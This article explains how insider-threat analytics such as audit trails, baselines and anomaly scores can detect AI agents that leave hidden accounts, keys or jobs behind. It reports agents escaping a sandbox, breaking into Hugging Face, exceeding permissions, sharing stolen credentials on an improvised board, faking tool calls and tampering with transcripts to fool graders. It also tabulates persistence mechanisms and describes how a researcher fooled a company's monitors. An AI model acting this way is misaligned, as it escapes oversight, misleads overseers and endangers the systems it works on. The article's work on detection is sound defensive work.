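# Detecting covert persistence by AI agents with insider threat analytics

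## Insider threats, AI agents and the records they leave

Insider threat analytics are methods for finding misuse of computer systems by people who have permission to use them. A security team records what each account does, works out what is normal for it, and investigates activity that differs from it. The methods date from about 1980 and were first used to monitor employees. Organisations now give the same kind of access to AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Covert persistence occurs when an agent leaves something in place after its task ends, such as a new account or a script that keeps running, that nobody authorised and the agent did not disclose. Whether methods made for employees can detect this depends a good deal on which records exist and how many false alarms an analyst can tolerate.

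### Insiders

Under the definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), people count as insiders if they have authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, or had it in the past. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. The threat is that such a person will use that access to do harm, wittingly or not. The definition therefore covers both an employee who mistypes an address and emails a confidential document to a competitor and one who sabotages equipment over a grievance. Because the definition does not depend on intent, investigators can examine what an AI agent did without first settling what it intended.

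Passwords, firewalls and malware filters keep out unauthorised people, but insiders routinely pass them. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. for a classified customer, classifies threats by whether a person may use the computer and whether that person may use the particular data or program. Someone with no right to use the computer is an external penetrator, even if he works in the building. Someone with an account who reaches data outside his permissions commits internal penetration. Someone who has both permissions and abuses them commits what the firm called misfeasance, which access controls don't block because the access is authorised. The firm expected audit trails, the running records a computer keeps of its use, to be "virtually the only method" of detecting actions that were authorised but excessive.

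Audit trails expose some insiders better than others. The firm described a masquerader, who works under someone else's identity and so adds activity to that person's record, often at unusual hours or in unusual volumes. A legitimate user who abuses his own account may leave nothing unusual in the record, and the firm conceded that no statistical method would catch him taking two extra records or printing Snoopy calendars. The clandestine user is the hardest to detect, because he has seized supervisory control of the machine and can work below the level at which it writes its records. An AI agent can end up in any of these positions by using a credential it found, misusing its own, or gaining administrator rights on the machine that keeps the logs.

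### AI agents

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that treats some of that text as requests to use tools, carries out the requests, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop can run for hundreds of steps without a person looking at any of them.

OpenAI described a working set-up of this kind in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each run had its own container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small computer, where the agent could have a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. The container was part of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the agent away from the company's other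 systems and the public internet. Engineers controlled the sandbox's network boundary separately from the container. Some workloads were meant to run with no internet or tools, while others could browse through a filtered cache or fetch packages from an internal store. Many agents ran at once, and they reached that store with a credential that many workloads shared by design.

Official guidance does not yet treat an AI agent as an insider. CISA's definition of an insider begins with "any person". The agency revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, but not its wider role in insider incidents. A practitioner quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* wanted continuous behavioural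 analytics to cover agents with broad and often persistent permissions, as well as human users.

Researchers had already used the word "insider" for agents. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) presented language models as possible insider threats after a stress test of 16 models in simulated companies, where the models had harmless business goals and could send email on their own and read sensitive information. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) mainly covers an agent that somebody has compromised or misdirected and that keeps working under valid credentials while it alters records or removes data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term "agentic insider threat" for cases with no outside adversary, in which training has given the agent a goal people didn't intend and the agent behaves correctly whenever anyone tests it.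 The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from the definition and doesn't show how common such agents are, but it is a fair reason to keep monitoring agents after deployment.

AI agents resemble human insiders less closely than *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* suggests when it calls the analogy "precise". The survey itself notes that traditional insider threats depend on human motivation and limited attention. An agent does not get tired, and it has no debts, resignation letter or quarrel with a manager for a colleague to notice. Defenders lose those warning signs, but every action an agent takes passes through software that can record it.

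### The records

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to repair a failing test on a build server, the machine that assembles the company's software. The agent repairs the test but also adds a scheduled job that runs a small script every night, and its closing summary does not mention the job.

Several logs may hold a trace of this. The login record includes the account, the machine and the time. A command log lists each program that started and the account that started it. File events record the change to the server's schedule, and network events record where the script connects each night and how much data it sends. If the agent had created a new cloud account or access key instead, the control-plane logs would record it. These logs cover the interfaces administrators use to create and change accounts, permissions, networks and machines.

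Two more records exist for agents but not for human employees. The software around the model can log the exact request and result of every tool call. It can also keep the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI listed monitoring this reasoning among its measures after the Hugging Face incident. The reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not be a complete account of why the agent acted.

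Both records cover only the agent's own steps, which limits their use in detecting persistence. They include the agent's creation of the nightly job. After the agent's run ends, the script keeps running without a model or tool calls, so only ordinary server and network logs can show its activity.

Ordinary logs also have gaps. James P. Anderson Co. found that its customer's audit trails came from the accounting system, so their contents suited billing better than security. It also found that programmers could often open database files directly without leaving any trace in the application's log. The firm proposed recording activity independently at several points, so that an intruder would have to subvert every record to stay hidden. It acknowledged that this would also make more work for the people who read the records.

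### From log line to analyst

If the server logged the change to its schedule, a collector copies the log entry to a central store, usually a security information and event management system (SIEM), which also holds records from other sources. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) lists what organisations typically combine at this stage: system logs, a SIEM, behavioural analytics, machine-learning analysis of logs, and people.

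The analyst next has to identify which entity produced the log line. An entity is anything whose behaviour analysts track, whether a person, a device, a service account or an agent. The account name is usually enough to identify an employee. If forty agents share one credential, the analyst also has to match the time and the container against the tool-call logs to find the right agent. OpenAI named poor attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its sandbox controls were meant to address.

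Then comes a score, a number for how far the event departs from what is normal. An early and very simple one is in the 1980 report. For each hour of the day, James P. Anderson Co. took a user's usual number of logins, A, and the number on the day under examination, B, and added up the squared differences:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{24} (A_i - B_i)^2$$

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. With an example cut-off of 30, the users who scored 107 and 41 go into the report for the security officer. The firm also saw that the method fails for users who normally work at all hours, because none of their logins count as out of hours. This applies to many agents, which start whenever a task arrives.

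Once a day, the firm's prototype sorted the audit records by user and session, compared each session with fixed limits and with the history of similar sessions, and reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. (On a bell curve, about 1 per cent of values lie that far out, not the 5 per cent the firm gave.) It checked users with no history against the fixed limits only. Agents that exist for a single run raise the same difficulty, because if an analyst treats each run as a separate entity, none of them has a history. Tracking the agent's role or service account over many runs provides a history for comparison.

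If the nightly job scores above the cut-off, the system raises an alert and an analyst triages it, quickly deciding whether it is worth pursuing. The analyst looks for a request or approval that would explain the job, reads the agent's instructions and tool calls, and either closes the alert or escalates it. After an escalation, responders stop the agent, revoke its credentials, preserve the evidence and remove the job. Removing the job is easy to forget, but its script can keep running after the agent is stopped.

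The volume of data makes triage difficult. In *Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and Human Computer Threats*, a study for the US Army, Bassham and Polk (1992) thought it unlikely that an administrator would spot policy violations even with auditing, because auditing produced so much data.

### Known misuse and unusual behaviour

Either misuse detection or anomaly detection could raise an alert about the nightly job. In misuse detection, somebody defines bad behaviour in advance and the system treats everything else as normal. A rule that no agent account may create scheduled jobs on a build server would catch this job at once, but would miss a form of persistence that the rule's author had not thought of. In anomaly detection, the system learns what is normal and flags everything else, so it might catch the job because no agent in that role had ever created one. It can detect methods nobody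 has described before, but it also flags harmless changes in behaviour when an agent gets a new assignment. If agents in that role create scheduled jobs every day, it would not flag this one.

Both approaches go back to the 1980s. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, presented at a conference in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987, set out the general form of anomaly detection. A system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares each new audit record with that profile, reports what does not fit, and updates the profile. The model did not depend on any particular computer or type of attack, and many later systems followed it. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, credits a prototype that the research institute SRI began for the US Navy in 1985 as the first system to combine statistics and rules. SRI later built NIDES, whose statistical part learned what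 was normal for single users, groups, remote machines and the system as a whole. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a rule-based system that summarised each user's network activity in a weekly profile and compared it with experts' written definitions of misuse.

The largest public effort aimed specifically at insiders was Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a $35 million programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2014. According to DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales*, the programme was meant to find anomalies in massive data sets, starting with harmful actions by trusted individuals amid everyday network activity. DARPA told prospective contractors that the programme concentrated on malevolent insiders who had "started out as 'good guys'", and that it wanted to detect the change before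 or shortly after it happened. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* describes the test data, which came from monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 people at an unnamed business. The software recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person each day, or about 5.5 million a day in total.

Analysts can compare an insider who turns malicious with that person's earlier honest behaviour, but an agent may have no honest past. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* separates agents whose behaviour drifts over time from agents with a dormant fault that a trigger sets off. It recommends long-term behavioural monitoring for the first kind and points to research on the trigger mechanism inside the model for the second. Drift resembles the human case that ADAMS targeted. An agent that plants a scheduled job on its first day has no earlier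 good conduct, so the analyst has to compare it with other agents or with a rule.

Commercial products adopted profiling under the name user behaviour analytics. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which also covers devices, applications and servers. An AI agent fits UEBA without any new theory because it is another entity with a history of actions.

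### Counting hits and false alarms

Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles" rather than needles in haystacks. Nearly everyone in the data is an authorised user at work, so any detector will flag some of them wrongly and miss some real cases. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 agent sessions, of which 100 (1 per cent) leave covert persistence behind. Insider messages make up the same share of the artificial logs in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*.

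| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covert persistence | 90 (true positives) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless session | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, here 90 out of 288, or about 31 per cent. More than two in three alerts are therefore false, even though the detector's recall and false-positive rate look respectable. Precision also falls as real cases become rarer, even if the detector does not change. This is called the base-rate problem.

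Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent, higher than this detector's 97.9 per cent.

Outside a test, analysts can measure precision by triaging their alerts and counting how many were real. They can't measure recall the same way, because missed sessions look like all the other sessions without an alert. To measure recall, somebody has to plant cases and withhold the answers, as the organisers of ADAMS did when they gave research teams the details of the test scenarios only after the teams had produced their results.

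## What covert persistence and side channels are

The nightly job that the agent left on the build server is covert persistence because it outlasts the task, nobody with the authority to approve it did so, and the agent did not disclose it. Access that an agent leaves behind, such as an account or a key, is also covert persistence if it meets these three conditions, even if nobody uses it.

If the job had stopped when the task ended, the agent would have committed ordinary misuse. OpenAI described a training task in which an agent had to set the time of a post on a test website. It had no tool for this, so it gave itself administrator rights over its environment and used those. Nobody approved that. If the system deleted the agent's container after the run, the extra rights disappeared too, but on a shared server they would have stayed.

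If somebody had approved the job and the agent had only left it out of its summary, the fault would be poor documentation. If nobody had approved the job but the agent had mentioned it there, the agent would have overstepped its task openly. Someone would still have to decide whether to remove the job, but they would know it was there.

Approval and disclosure both require a person. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face incident received assignments from other agents and may have taken them for instructions. Such an assignment counts as authorisation only if a person gave the other agent the right to assign that kind of work. Similarly, an agent that has told only other agents about an account has not disclosed it.

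Disclosure is better understood as telling the responsible person somewhere they can be expected to look, such as the closing summary or a change request, than as any written mention. It is less clear whether writing something in the agent's reasoning counts. OpenAI found its models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive automated graders, and it would be odd to call those attempts disclosed.

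### Footholds and unknown access paths

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' techniques grouped by purpose. One purpose is persistence, which MITRE defines as keeping access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Persistence techniques include creating accounts, adding keys to existing accounts, setting programs to run when the machine starts, and replacing legitimate software with altered copies.

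An AI agent could use any of these mechanisms, but MITRE wrote its definition for adversaries. An adversary's presence is unauthorised from the start, so MITRE did not need to include conditions about approval and disclosure. An agent, however, is supposed to be on the system, and the interruption that matters is the end of its task. Many of the mechanisms are also ordinary administrative tools, so an analyst who finds one still has to check whether anyone approved it. MITRE notes that updaters and messaging programs commonly use one of the listed Windows services for background file transfers, and that developers often install macOS launch agents to update software.

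Research on human saboteurs comes closer to the agent's position, because saboteurs usually start with legitimate access. The US Secret Service and CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, studied about 150 insider incidents in US critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002, of which 49 were cases of IT sabotage. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, modelled the 30 sabotage cases with enough information. They define an access path as one or more access points that lead to a critical system. In the cases they modelled, 75 per cent of the insiders created access paths that the organisation did not know about. (That is not a whole number out of 30, so the percentage probably rests on fewer cases.)

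Many insiders prepared these paths before they lost their jobs. Employers gave 90 per cent of the 49 saboteurs administrator or other privileged access when hiring them. By the time of the attack, 59 per cent were former employees and 57 per cent had no authorised access. PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reported that nearly two-thirds of the 49 had compromised accounts, created backdoor accounts or used shared ones. Moore and colleagues use "backdoor account" to mean an unauthorised account that only its creator knows about. In 87 per cent of the modelled cases, the organisation failed to detect technical preparations of some kind.

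All of these cases came to light, so the figures exclude persistence that nobody found. Moore and colleagues also warn that one cannot generalise from such case comparisons with any confidence. Their account of how organisations lose track of access is more useful here than the percentages. An insider adds an unknown access path by creating an account or stealing a password, and each path makes the next step easier to conceal. Organisations also create unknown paths by forgetting what access they have granted. In one example, a manager gives a developer the administrator password during a busy period and nobody records who has it. After the manager resigns, the developer still has the password and nobody else remembers that.

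An unknown access path can start out properly approved, whereas covert persistence is unapproved from the start. Covert persistence also includes code that keeps running without giving anyone access.

### Stubbornness, memory and rogue deployments

OpenAI's incident report uses "persistence" in two senses. The first is tenacity, in that the models rarely gave up on a task. The second applies to a "persistent" user account that an agent created on Artifactory, the company's internal package store. The account could outlast the agent's run, so only this second sense might involve covert persistence.

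Tenacity can lead to covert persistence. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked.

Developers often give agents a memory where they can save notes between runs. The notes outlast the task, and the developer can read them, but approving the memory store does not mean approving everything an agent might write there. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who persistently change an agent's behaviour by adding instructions or preferences to its memory. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes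 to an agent's settings, which can last "beyond the life of a single agent" and affect every agent that shares them. In both entries the agent is the victim, but an agent with permission to edit its own memory or settings could have the same effect on its successors.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a larger problem, a rogue deployment, as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". An unused key is not a rogue deployment, since no agent is running. A rogue deployment that lasted would almost certainly need covert persistence, because its agents would need machines to run on and credentials to use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident do not fit METR's definition neatly, because OpenAI had launched them but did not know what many of them were doing.

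METR assessed the risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) states that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

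Agents could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at stealth and at predicting what an adversary would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

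To test Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher also spent weeks at the company acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR inferred that doing the same would be very difficult for current models, because they have to reason in readable text on hard tasks.

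These conclusions are only moderately reassuring about covert persistence. METR's limit applies to deployments of significant scale that a company is actively investigating, and a single key that nobody is looking for is far smaller. METR also acknowledged weaknesses in its process. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and could redact or anonymise it, although they had no right to approve the public report. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve working relationships, it also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its findings from early 2026 may not hold for later models.

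### Side channels

A side channel is a path that passes information but that nobody provided for that purpose. The security literature usually calls it a "covert channel", a term that Lampson (1973) used more narrowly in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The confinement problem is how a customer can run someone else's program and stop it from sending his data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence.

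Lampson's examples begin with obvious leaks, such as a program writing data to a file that its owner can read later. A program could also encode information in the bill for its services. More subtly, it could change whether a file is available or how fast the machine runs, and another program could observe the change. With suitable encoding, even a tiny effect on speed can carry information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

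In a storage channel, one program changes something that the system stores and another program reads it, immediately or later. A timing channel conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens, as Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Lampson reserved "covert" for channels that were not intended to carry information, such as system load. Later writers often call both storage and timing channels covert, and some doubt that the two can be separated cleanly. The distinction matters to an investigator, who may find a stored message weeks later but can recover one sent through a timing channel only from a pattern in otherwise ordinary events.

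The message board was a storage channel. Agents wrote notes in files on Artifactory, and later in its directory names, although OpenAI had provided it for storing software packages. One of Lampson's rules applies here. If a confined program calls another program, the second program must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it not to leak. Many of the agents' separate containers could call Artifactory, which kept what they wrote.

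Lampson also considered a stricter rule, that a confined program may not call any other program, but rejected it as impractical. An agent under that rule could not install software, search the web or do most of what people use agents for. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where closing a channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

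"Side channel" has a different meaning in cryptography, where an outsider works out a device's secret key by measuring how long the device takes to encrypt data or how much power it draws. That leak is accidental, whereas in a timing channel between agents, one agent varies the timing so that another can read it.

### Hard cases

If a user asks for a nightly backup, the scheduled job that performs it is authorised and not hidden. If the job also sends a copy to an outside address, that part is unauthorised because the user didn't ask for it. Vague requests are harder to judge. For example, two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether an instruction to keep the tests passing covers a nightly repair script. An organisation can avoid much of this ambiguity by listing the lasting changes that always need explicit approval.

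An agent may also create an access token with permission and never delete it. If the permission was for one task, the token becomes unauthorised when the task ends, and it is covert persistence if the agent did not mention it. This is true even though the agent was probably careless, because anyone who finds the token can use it. If the permission had no end date, the token is a known access path that the organisation may later forget, like the developer's administrator password.

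A note in a shared memory file is not covert persistence on its own, because it is neither access nor running code. It is not a side channel either if developers provided the file for agents' notes. A note that contains a working password, however, does leave access behind. Instructions are harder to classify, because a language model can act on text much as a computer acts on code. One workable test is whether later agents load the file automatically. If they do, an unapproved instruction in it works like a start-up script and should count as covert persistence. If an agent has to find the note and decide to follow it, the note is closer to a message.

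The last case is an agent that reuses credentials an earlier one left behind. On 10 July 2026 an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. This was covert persistence, even though the agent had not created the credentials, because it set up access that would outlast its run and told only other agents. A later agent that logs in with one of the credentials misuses that access but sets up nothing new, unless it also leaves something behind.

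Human saboteurs often came back to accounts they had secretly created, but when an agent's run ends, a different agent usually continues the work. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of agents. Other agents set up automated "trip-wires" that sent information to the board after the agents had stopped running. An analyst who tracks each run separately could miss these connections.

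### Intent

These verdicts don't depend on the agent's intent. METR does consider what the agent knew when it rates incidents. One scale measures how far an agent knowingly exceeded the scope the user intended, and another measures what it did to avoid detection. Intent matters to a developer because an agent that forgot to remove a token may need better clean-up instructions, while one that hid a token may be unsafe to use at all. It matters less for detection, because the defender has to find and revoke the token either way.

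An investigator can only infer intent from ordinary logs. A deleted log entry or a job with a misleading name is fairly good evidence of concealment. An action missing from a summary is weak evidence, since summaries leave out most of what an agent did. Investigators of human sabotage could also look for a motive outside the logs, since 92 per cent of the insiders in the 49 cases attacked after a dismissal, dispute, demotion or other bad event at work.

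For agents, the nearest substitute is their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to trick an automated scorer, not people. Investigators could have found the tampering in server logs, but not this reason for it.

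However, most of the transcripts seemed to lack a small amount of activity, and about 7 per cent contained tool calls that agents had faked. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although that model had taken part in the incident and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Written reasoning can support a finding of intent, but an agent that wrote nothing about a leftover token may have forgotten it or chosen not to mention it.

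### Forms of persistence and the records they leave

Most of the forms below come from MITRE's catalogues, including *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, which describes how altered tools can influence an agent over the long term. The records exist only if the organisation has turned on the relevant logging and kept the logs. The last column matters because the agent's own tool-call log ends when its run ends.

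| What stays behind | Record of the change | Record of later activity |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Account-creation event in the system, directory or control-plane log | Logins under the new name |
| Extra key or token on an existing account | Credential event in the control-plane log, or a change to the file of accepted keys | Use of the key after the task, or from an unfamiliar machine |
| Added role or group membership | Permission change in the directory or control-plane log | Actions the account could not perform before |
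| Newly registered device | Enrolment record in the login or device-management system | Logins from that device |
| Connected outside application | Consent record in the online service's audit log | The application's requests for data |
| Scheduled job | Change to the machine's schedule | Programs that start at regular times |
| Start-up program or service | Change to start-up settings or service files | Programs that start with the machine or at login |
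| Code that runs after a chosen event | Change to the trigger's settings | Programs that start after that event |
| Altered program or plug-in | File change or installation record | Unusual commands or connections from a familiar program |
| New or altered container service | Audit log of the container-management system | Containers with no matching request |
| Changed agent settings | Version history of the settings file | The same change in behaviour across several agents |
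| Unapproved instruction in agent memory | Write history of the memory store | Later runs that load the entry and act on it |
| Altered agent tool | Change to the tool's code or description | Tool results or connections that do not match the request |
| Credential left for other agents | Write to a shared file or store | The same credential in use by an unrelated run |

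## Baselines and anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how unusual an event is, such as a nightly job on a server, by comparing it with a baseline. A baseline is a model of what is normal for an entity or for a group of similar entities. Without this comparison, an analyst cannot tell from the job's log entry whether such a job is unusual on that server.

### Building a baseline

Most baselines begin with software that counts what each entity did in each time window of a log. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) describe the steps for login records in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, based on work at the bank Wells Fargo. From the most recent 14 days of records, they count the applications each user or device logged in to, the network addresses and devices it used, and the types of login request it made. They also calculate the share of its logins that succeeded. Their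 users include automated services. A team that monitors agents could also count tool calls, changed files, newly started programs, and new accounts or keys.

The anomalies a count reveals depend on the length of its time window. Fifty failed logins in an hour are obvious in an hourly count, but one failed login a day is not, so Ghantasala and colleagues also compute some of their counts over a whole day.

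If a baseline is built only from an entity's own past, an entity that has always behaved oddly looks normal. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore also compare each user with peers, such as people in the same role. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, an agent that starts reading payroll files may depart from its own past behavior but still look ordinary beside the other agents in the finance department.

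Counts also miss events that matter because they are new. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector that records every pairing of an entity with an attribute during a learning period, then flags new pairings. The new attribute might be an unfamiliar device or dataset for a person, a new network destination for a service, or, for running code, a program that no machine in the organisation has run before. The nightly job could raise several of these flags, since the agent's role had never changed a schedule, the script was new to the server, and it may have connected to a new address.

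Some unusual activity is expected, such as a finance team's work at the end of a quarter. Ghantasala and colleagues filter it out using information about the organisation. For agents, the most useful information of this kind is a list of approved changes.

### Simple scores

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between a new value $x$ and the mean $\mu$ of past values:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

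Suppose a build agent's service account made 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22 and 90 outbound connections on seven successive days, and 50 on the eighth. The first seven days have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 26.5, so the eighth day is only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Its score is this low because the day with 90 connections raised both the mean and the standard deviation.

For their peer comparison, Ghantasala and colleagues use a version that resists such outliers. It replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a value from the median:

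$$z = \frac{x-\text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. In the example the median is 20 and the MAD is 1, so 50 connections score 20.2. On an account this regular, even a small increase can score high. A day with 24 connections scores 2.7, which is past the 2.58 limit that James P. Anderson Co. used in 1980. Comparing the agent with its peers can give a lower score. If other agents in the same role have a median of 26 and a MAD of 4, then 50 connections score 4.0.

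An exponentially weighted average lets the baseline follow recent behaviour without storing the whole history. Each day it moves a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new value:

$$m_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average of 20 connections a day, a day with 50 moves the average to 23. If the account keeps making 50 a day, the average passes 35 on the seventh day and reaches about 47 after three weeks. By then the new level looks normal, whether the agent has a new assignment or is misbehaving.

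For categories such as types of action, rarity works better than distance. Ghantasala and colleagues score a value $v$ by the negative logarithm of its smoothed frequency:

$$\text{rarity}(v) = -\ln\frac{n(v)+1}{N+K}$$

Here $n(v)$ is how often the entity has produced that value, $N$ is its total number of events, and $K$ is the number of different values. For an agent account with 2,000 events of 20 types, running the tests, which it has done 999 times, scores 0.7. Creating a scheduled job, which it has never done, scores 7.6. If it had created one job before, a first-seen flag would no longer fire, but the rarity score would still be 6.9. The score also depends on how much history the account has. If it had only 30 past events, creating its first scheduled job would score 3.9.

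### Keeping the baseline current

An entity with little history has an unreliable baseline. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore blend the entity's own baseline with that of its category. The entity's own baseline gets a weight of $n/(n+\kappa)$, where $n$ is its number of events and $\kappa$ is the number of events at which the two baselines count equally. With $n = 10$ and $\kappa = 50$, an agent's own average of 60 connections counts for one-sixth and its role's average of 24 counts for five-sixths, which gives a baseline of 30. They also switch off first-seen flags until an entity has a minimum history, because otherwise everything a new employee did would look new.

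Daily baseline updates leave out flagged events until somebody has resolved them. Harmless events then go back in, and malicious ones stay out permanently. Without this quarantine, two weeks of misuse would become part of the baseline. The quarantine excludes only flagged events, so misuse that began before monitoring or increased gradually can still enter the baseline.

Whole populations also drift. When the distribution of scores shifts from one period to the next, Ghantasala and colleagues reset the cut-off and have someone check whether the organisation itself has changed.

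### Scores from learned models

These simple scores consider one feature at a time. A login from a new device at an unusual hour to a rarely used application may be odd only in combination. An isolation forest handles combinations by growing many random trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the events at a random value, and repeats until each event is alone. Unusual events end up alone after few splits. If $\bar h$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate an event, and $c$ is the average expected for the sample size, the score is

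$$s = 2^{-\bar h / c}$$

For trees grown on 256 events, $c$ is about 10.2. An event scores 0.5 if it takes 10.2 splits to isolate, 0.44 if it takes 12, and 0.76 if it takes 4.

Ghantasala and colleagues then set the cut-off by the number of alerts that analysts can review. If a team scores 10,000 sessions a day and can read 20 alerts, the cut-off is the score that 99.8 per cent of sessions fall below. This controls the analysts' workload, but all 20 alerts could still be false.

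One test applied a reduced version of the method to real logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team (security staff playing attackers) had compromised some accounts. This version had an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen red-team case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A forest that used only simple counts scored 0.76, as did a rule that ranked users by how many new machines they contacted. Removing the peer comparison from the method raised its AUC to 0.77, but its ten highest-scoring alerts each day then included five of the 60 red-team cases, down from seven. The logs contained no job roles, so the peer groups came from statistical clustering, and 60 cases are too few to settle whether peer comparison helps. The results are still a good reason to try the new-machine rule before building anything elaborate.

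An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If it has trained only on normal activity, it rebuilds normal activity more accurately than unfamiliar activity, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. Activity logs pose a problem because people do nothing most of the time, and a network can achieve a low error by reproducing the zeros that record this inactivity.

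*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) split each window into a record of whether anything happened in each time slot and a record of how much. The network's error on amounts counted only in slots with activity. On CERT's simulated company logs, the best score for attacks lasting a few days or less relied almost entirely on whether activity occurred. Amounts helped only with longer attacks. A leftover credential resembles the shorter attacks, since it may go unused for weeks before a single login, and that login need not involve much activity.

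Detection of short attacks was also fragile. Beadles and Cain measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. Adding 8 per cent more data from unrelated users cut this area from 0.75 to 0.57 for short attacks, but only from 0.83 to 0.82 for long ones. With all types of attack mixed together, the area was 0.78 for a 24-hour window and 0.63 for a 32-hour window, probably because the longer window joined one full day to part of the next. They chose the weights of the two parts on the same data they used for testing, so all of these figures are likely to be optimistic.

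Sequence models use the order of events. The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* learns which events usually follow which, ignores the time between them, and raises an alert when the next event is not among the likely ones. If a build agent normally commits its code or writes a summary after a test passes, an edit to the server's schedule at that point would stand out, even if the agent edits schedules at other times.

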